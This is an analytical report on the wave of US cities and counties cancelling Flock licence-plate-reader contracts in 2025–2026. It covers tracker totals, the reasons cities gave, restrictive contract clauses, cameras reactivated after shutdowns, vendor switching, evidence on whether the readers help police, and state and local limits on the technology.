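The Institute for Justice (2026), a law firm challenging plate readers in two federal lawsuits, keeps the most recent count. Its database lists 284 local governments that canceled or declined to renew a plate-reader contract between January 2025 and October 22, 2026. Nearly all the contracts were with Flock. The count predates San Diego's shutdown.

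Other trackers cover different periods and events. TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026) reports a total from Secure Justice, the nonprofit that sued Oakland. Common Dreams gives an earlier total from the campaign Ban Flock Cameras.

| Tracker | Period | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Flock Cameras | August 2021 to May 2026 | 82 | Terminated Flock contracts |
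| Secure Justice | 2021 to late August 2026 | 214 | Flock terminations, suspensions and nonrenewals |
| Institute for Justice | January 2025 to October 22, 2026 | 284 | Cancellations with any vendor, excluding pauses and switches |

All three groups oppose the cameras or want to restrict them, and the largest total seems to count Newport, Kentucky, and Newburgh, New York, twice. But the pace has clearly increased. Only about 20 of the 284 cancellations date from 2025, while Secure Justice counted 90 exits in August 2026 alone, four times as many as in July.

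Most of Flock's customers have stayed. The company says it has contracts with more than 6,000 municipalities, according to the Washington Examiner's *Flock CEO outlines policy changes after uproar over ‘surveillance’ network*, so the 284 cancellations are about 4.7 per cent of its customers. The share is 5.7 per cent using the 5,000 customers Flock reported in August, and 4.1 per cent using the 7,000 police agencies that ASIS International, a security industry association, reports. These are rough estimates, because some of the 284 had already left when Flock counted its customers and others canceled before installing a camera.

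Flock was also still growing. A spokesperson said in August that new city partnerships in 2026 had outnumbered nonrenewals by about ten to one. Secure Justice had counted 165 exits that year, which at that ratio would mean about 1,650 new customers. Flock did not disclose how many it had gained, and its "nonrenewals" may leave out contracts that cities ended early. The statement also came before the many cancellations of September and October.

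### What set the cancellations off

The database gives a short reason for most cancellations, and residents' objections are the most common. Many of those residents were reacting to news from elsewhere. In August 2026 The Washington Post found that more than 50 officers had been accused, charged or convicted over misuse of plate readers, some for tracking former partners (Gioino, 2026, *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate to bipartisan target*). Milwaukee County, Wisconsin, removed the cameras from its parks because of such stories.

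Other places found problems in their own records. Chandler, Arizona, left after an audit found misuse, and Woodburn, Oregon, left after an audit found that ICE had access. Five Wisconsin agencies quit after learning that their data had gone out of state. But Tempe, Arizona, shut off its readers even though its monthly audits had found no misuse. Mayor Corey Woods said the cameras had helped police but that "the risk of misuse is too great."

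Some governments gave reasons that had little to do with privacy. In Minnesota, Itasca County called its contract "easy money to cut", and the St. Louis County sheriff decided not to renew after thieves took half the cameras. Richmond, Virginia, said the system had become "less useful" because other local governments had stopped using it. Departures from a shared network can speed up in this way as it shrinks.

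Community-control ordinances explain few of these decisions. At least 18 places have such a law, and even if all 18 had canceled, they would make up only about 6 per cent of the list. Hundreds of places removed their cameras without the formal review process an ordinance provides. Cambridge, which has an ordinance, is on the list, and San Diego, which also has one, canceled later. Oakland and Berkeley have ordinances too but extended their Flock contracts, so a council with a formal review process may still keep the cameras. Four cities are too few to show whether an ordinance makes cancellation more likely.

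Many places also reversed their decisions early, when they had little to undo. The council in Oshkosh, Wisconsin, rescinded its contract one day after approving it, and the sheriff of Oceana County, Michigan, ended a 90-day trial after a week. Larger systems can be removed too. El Paso, Texas, shut down 150 cameras and barred city officials from deploying more without the council's approval.

### Contract terms that make leaving hard

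Most of the cancellations in the database are early terminations, and some contracts clearly allowed them. Midland, Texas, gave Flock 60 days' notice, and Manvel, Texas, gave 30. The agreement Flock proposed to Berkeley in March 2026 was much stricter, according to the Berkeley Police Accountability Board.

The draft had no clause for termination for convenience, which would let a customer leave simply because it no longer wanted the service. Berkeley could leave only if Flock became insolvent, closed, or failed to fix a "material breach" within 30 days, and the contract did not define that term. Flock could leave if a scandal in Berkeley threatened the company's reputation. If a city signed a five-year contract on such terms for $75,000 a year and its council changed its mind after two years, the city would still owe $225,000 unless the company had breached the contract.

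The draft also capped Flock's liability at the fees paid in the previous 12 months, about $65,000 to $80,000 for each program. The cap applied even if a carelessly configured setting let federal agencies search the city's data. A single lawsuit over such a mistake could cost a city more than the cap, and Flock would have less financial reason to prevent the mistake.

A third clause let Flock transfer the agreement to a buyer without Berkeley's consent. The council might choose a vendor for its privacy promises and later find a different company holding the data, with no right to leave the contract. Flock would also keep a permanent license to use anonymized data. The board warned that plate records with times and places are easy to link back to people, so canceling would not fully retrieve the data the city had handed over.

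The board asked for a right to end the contract on reasonable notice, a veto over transfers, a higher liability cap and written proof that Flock had deleted the data. Berkeley later extended only the plate readers, and for only one year, which limits the harm from any bad clause that remains.

When a contract renews automatically, a program can continue without a vote if legislators miss the cancellation deadline. Tompkins County, New York, voted 12–1 to cancel its contract before it renewed. Councils can also use the budget, as Dane County, Wisconsin, did when its board voted 32–1 to remove the funding.

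Leaving a vendor is harder when its plate readers are part of a police platform. EFF describes market analysts praising the "moats" that integrated products create against competitors. A small town can cancel one subscription, but a department that runs its video, drones and case records through the same company would have to buy new hardware, move its data, retrain officers and rewrite its policies. The cancellations mostly concern plate readers, so they provide little evidence that a city could leave a full platform as easily.

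### Cameras that came back after a shutdown

Suspending a program does not always stop it from growing. After the Cambridge council voted in October 2025 to pause the city's plate readers, Flock installed two more cameras without the city's knowledge. The city ended its contract with Flock in December, citing a "breach of trust", according to the Institute for Justice.

The Berkeley board reports a similar incident in Eugene, Oregon, where Flock reactivated a camera after police had ordered it shut down, and the department found out from a member of the public. Either incident could have been an honest mistake, such as a technician following an outdated work order. But both cities depended on the company to carry out the shutdown, and neither could reliably check that it had.

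Some towns, including Oconomowoc, Wisconsin, decided to cover their cameras with bags until Flock removed them. This is a crude safeguard, but residents can see whether it is in place. A city should also ask Flock to cancel any pending installations and have its own staff confirm that outside agencies can no longer search the stored records.

### Changing the vendor

A city that leaves Flock may keep using plate readers. MPR News' *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening* (2026) reports that some cities are switching to Axon, which the ACLU says presents itself as a "more ethical" alternative. The Institute for Justice excludes switches from the total in its database, so the database cannot show how common they are.

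In July 2026 the Los Angeles Police Department announced that it would not renew its Flock contract because of a dispute over who owned the data, according to The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (2026). The department was still negotiating with Flock in September, when the police commission approved a free trial of Axon license plate readers. Boston also turned to other vendors after ending its Flock trial.

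Other cities turned down a replacement for Flock. In March 2026, Tempe's council approved a free 60-day trial of three Axon readers as a possible replacement, according to Centers (2026), in *Cities are kicking out Flock. The surveillance might be here to stay*. But when the city shut off its 33 Flock readers in August, it said it would not hire another company. Englewood, Colorado, rejected Axon cameras when it dropped Flock, and Albany, California, voted against Motorola's readers three days before its Flock contract expired.

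Whether switching vendors helps depends on the original complaint. A new contract could settle who owns the data or prevent sharing across state lines. But another company's readers will still record every passing car, so switching won't help residents who object to that.

### What police lose when the cameras go

Police departments and vendors argue that removing plate readers leaves crimes unsolved. Flock says its cameras helped close about a million investigations and locate about 10,000 missing people in a year, Gioino reports. The network has more than 120,000 cameras and scans more than 20 billion vehicles a month, so that is about eight investigations per camera a year, or one for every 240,000 scans. A city might reasonably accept that many scans to find a kidnapped child. Flock's figures, like Denver's and San Diego's totals, include cases that police would have closed anyway.

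Randomized experiments can separate the effect of license plate readers from that of ordinary police work. In *License plate reader (LPR) police patrols in crime hot spots* (2011), Lum and colleagues randomly assigned half of 30 high-crime areas in two neighboring Virginia jurisdictions to receive patrols with plate readers. The patrols did not measurably reduce crime in general or the vehicle crimes they targeted. But the experiment used only a few car-mounted readers, so a dense network of fixed cameras might have a different effect.

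In a randomized test in Vallejo, California, which the police officer Jason Potts described in 2018, patrol cars with plate readers detected 140 per cent more stolen vehicles than those without. More than a third of the alerts were misreads, so officers still had to check each plate before stopping anyone. Los Angeles also had false alerts, though their scale is hard to compare with Vallejo's. The city's inspector general found that police had investigated 161 car owners in two months because Flock's readers wrongly flagged their vehicles as stolen, according to The Record.

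The clearance rate, the share of reported crimes that police solve, is a better measure of how much license plate readers help investigations. Koper and Lum (2019), in *The Impacts of Large-Scale License Plate Reader Deployment on Criminal Investigations*, found signs that extensive use of readers may improve clearance rates for car theft and robbery. The study was not a randomized experiment, so something other than the readers may explain part of the improvement. The evidence that readers help police recover stolen cars, and perhaps solve some other crimes, is stronger than the evidence that they deter crime.

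The cancellations could provide a better test. Researchers could compare how clearance rates changed after the shutdowns with how they changed in similar cities that kept their cameras. Cities that choose to cancel may differ from those that don't, so the most useful cases would be those where a state order shut off the cameras regardless of local crime.

### How long bans last

San Francisco's Board of Supervisors banned facial recognition by city agencies in May 2019, the first such ban in a major American city. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco police had asked outside agencies to run facial recognition searches at least five times since the ban, though none produced a match.

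In March 2024 the city's voters approved Proposition E, which loosened oversight of the police more broadly. It left the ban in place but changed the review process for other surveillance technology. Police can now use a new tool for up to a year before they submit a policy for it, and can keep using it after that unless the supervisors vote to reject the policy. Police previously needed approval from a majority of supervisors before using a tool, but now opponents need a majority to stop one that officers may already have relied on for a year.

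New Orleans reversed its ban more directly. The council banned facial recognition in December 2020 and partly repealed the ban about nineteen months later, as murders rose. Officers then got around even the looser rules by using Project NOLA's live alerts. Both cities had banned the technology by an ordinary council vote, so later councils or voters could change the rules when crime became a more urgent concern.

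A ban still forces supporters of a technology to argue for it in public. New Orleans officials had to win a vote to restore facial recognition, whereas police around San Diego had adopted it without one. More recently, Sedona, Arizona, and Bolivar, Missouri, banned plate readers when they canceled their contracts, and the Providence city council voted 10–4 in November 2026 to advance a ban on Flock cameras, according to DeFlock The USA's *Surveillance Daily* (2026). It is too early to know whether these bans will outlast a rise in crime.

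### Rules against slow accumulation

Canceling a program deals with its growth after it has happened. Rules such as expiry dates, combined reviews, consent to new features and state limits on data sharing could catch that growth earlier.

An expiry date ends a program unless officials vote to continue it. San Diego's yearly vote was close to an expiry date. New Bedford, Massachusetts, has instead put a time limit on the shutdown of a program. In September 2026 its council passed a temporary ordinance to keep Flock cameras off (Lennon, 2026, *City Council passes temporary ordinance continuing Flock shutdown*). Council member Shane Burgo said he wanted "tangible" regulation in the coming months, not a permanent ban. Supporters of the cameras have more reason to help write rules quickly when the cameras are off than when police are already using them.

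Expiry dates matter most when a program is not in the news. The wave of cancellations shows that governments will end contracts early after a scandal, but most small expansions never cause one. A scheduled vote takes place even if no journalist has found a problem, though it can become a formality if members receive only the police department's account of the past year.

Cities have rarely tried the kind of combined review that Berkeley's board requested for its four linked systems. In August 2026 the mayor of Atlanta ordered a 30-day review of the whole city's use of Flock cameras. This review is broader than a review of one upgrade, but it covers only one vendor, and it followed reports of police misuse.

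Oakland has partly tried requiring consent to new features, through its limits on drones and data sharing. Fortune (2026) reports that Flock has since given customers more control, including over which offenses outside agencies may search for. Flock also now requires officers to link each search to a case number, with emergency overrides flagged for review. These changes could prevent some misuse, but the company can revise them unless a contract protects them.

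Voluntary defaults also let each customer choose something weaker. Flock's standard retention period is now seven days, but the Los Angeles police contract allowed five years, according to Fortune's August 2026 report on Flock's privacy controversies. With steady traffic, that would keep about 260 times as many records. The town council in Barnstable, Massachusetts, voted 7–3 to cancel because the new safeguards it considered "fell short".

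States have tried limits on data sharing more than any of the other rules, with mixed results. In California and Illinois, agencies barred from access to license plate data still obtained it, but the laws gave officials grounds to act. Evanston and Oak Park, Illinois, canceled their contracts after the state investigated.

Texas and Florida instead restricted the cameras and their funding. On August 28, 2026, Texas governor Greg Abbott stopped state agencies from paying for Flock cameras, just before The Texas Tribune reported that one agency had secretly spent $30 million on them from a tax on car insurance. Three days later, Florida's transportation department barred all plate readers from state highways. Several Florida counties canceled their plate readers soon after the order. Hewitt, Texas, also canceled, citing the loss of state funding, and the sheriff of Stephens County dropped plans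 to install cameras.

These orders are easier to enforce than a limit on sharing, because an inspector can see a camera beside a highway but needs complete logs to trace a search. They are also imprecise. Florida's order removes a plate reader used only to find stolen cars along with one that feeds a national network, and it doesn't cover cameras on local roads. But it applies to every manufacturer, so a city can't get around it by changing vendors.
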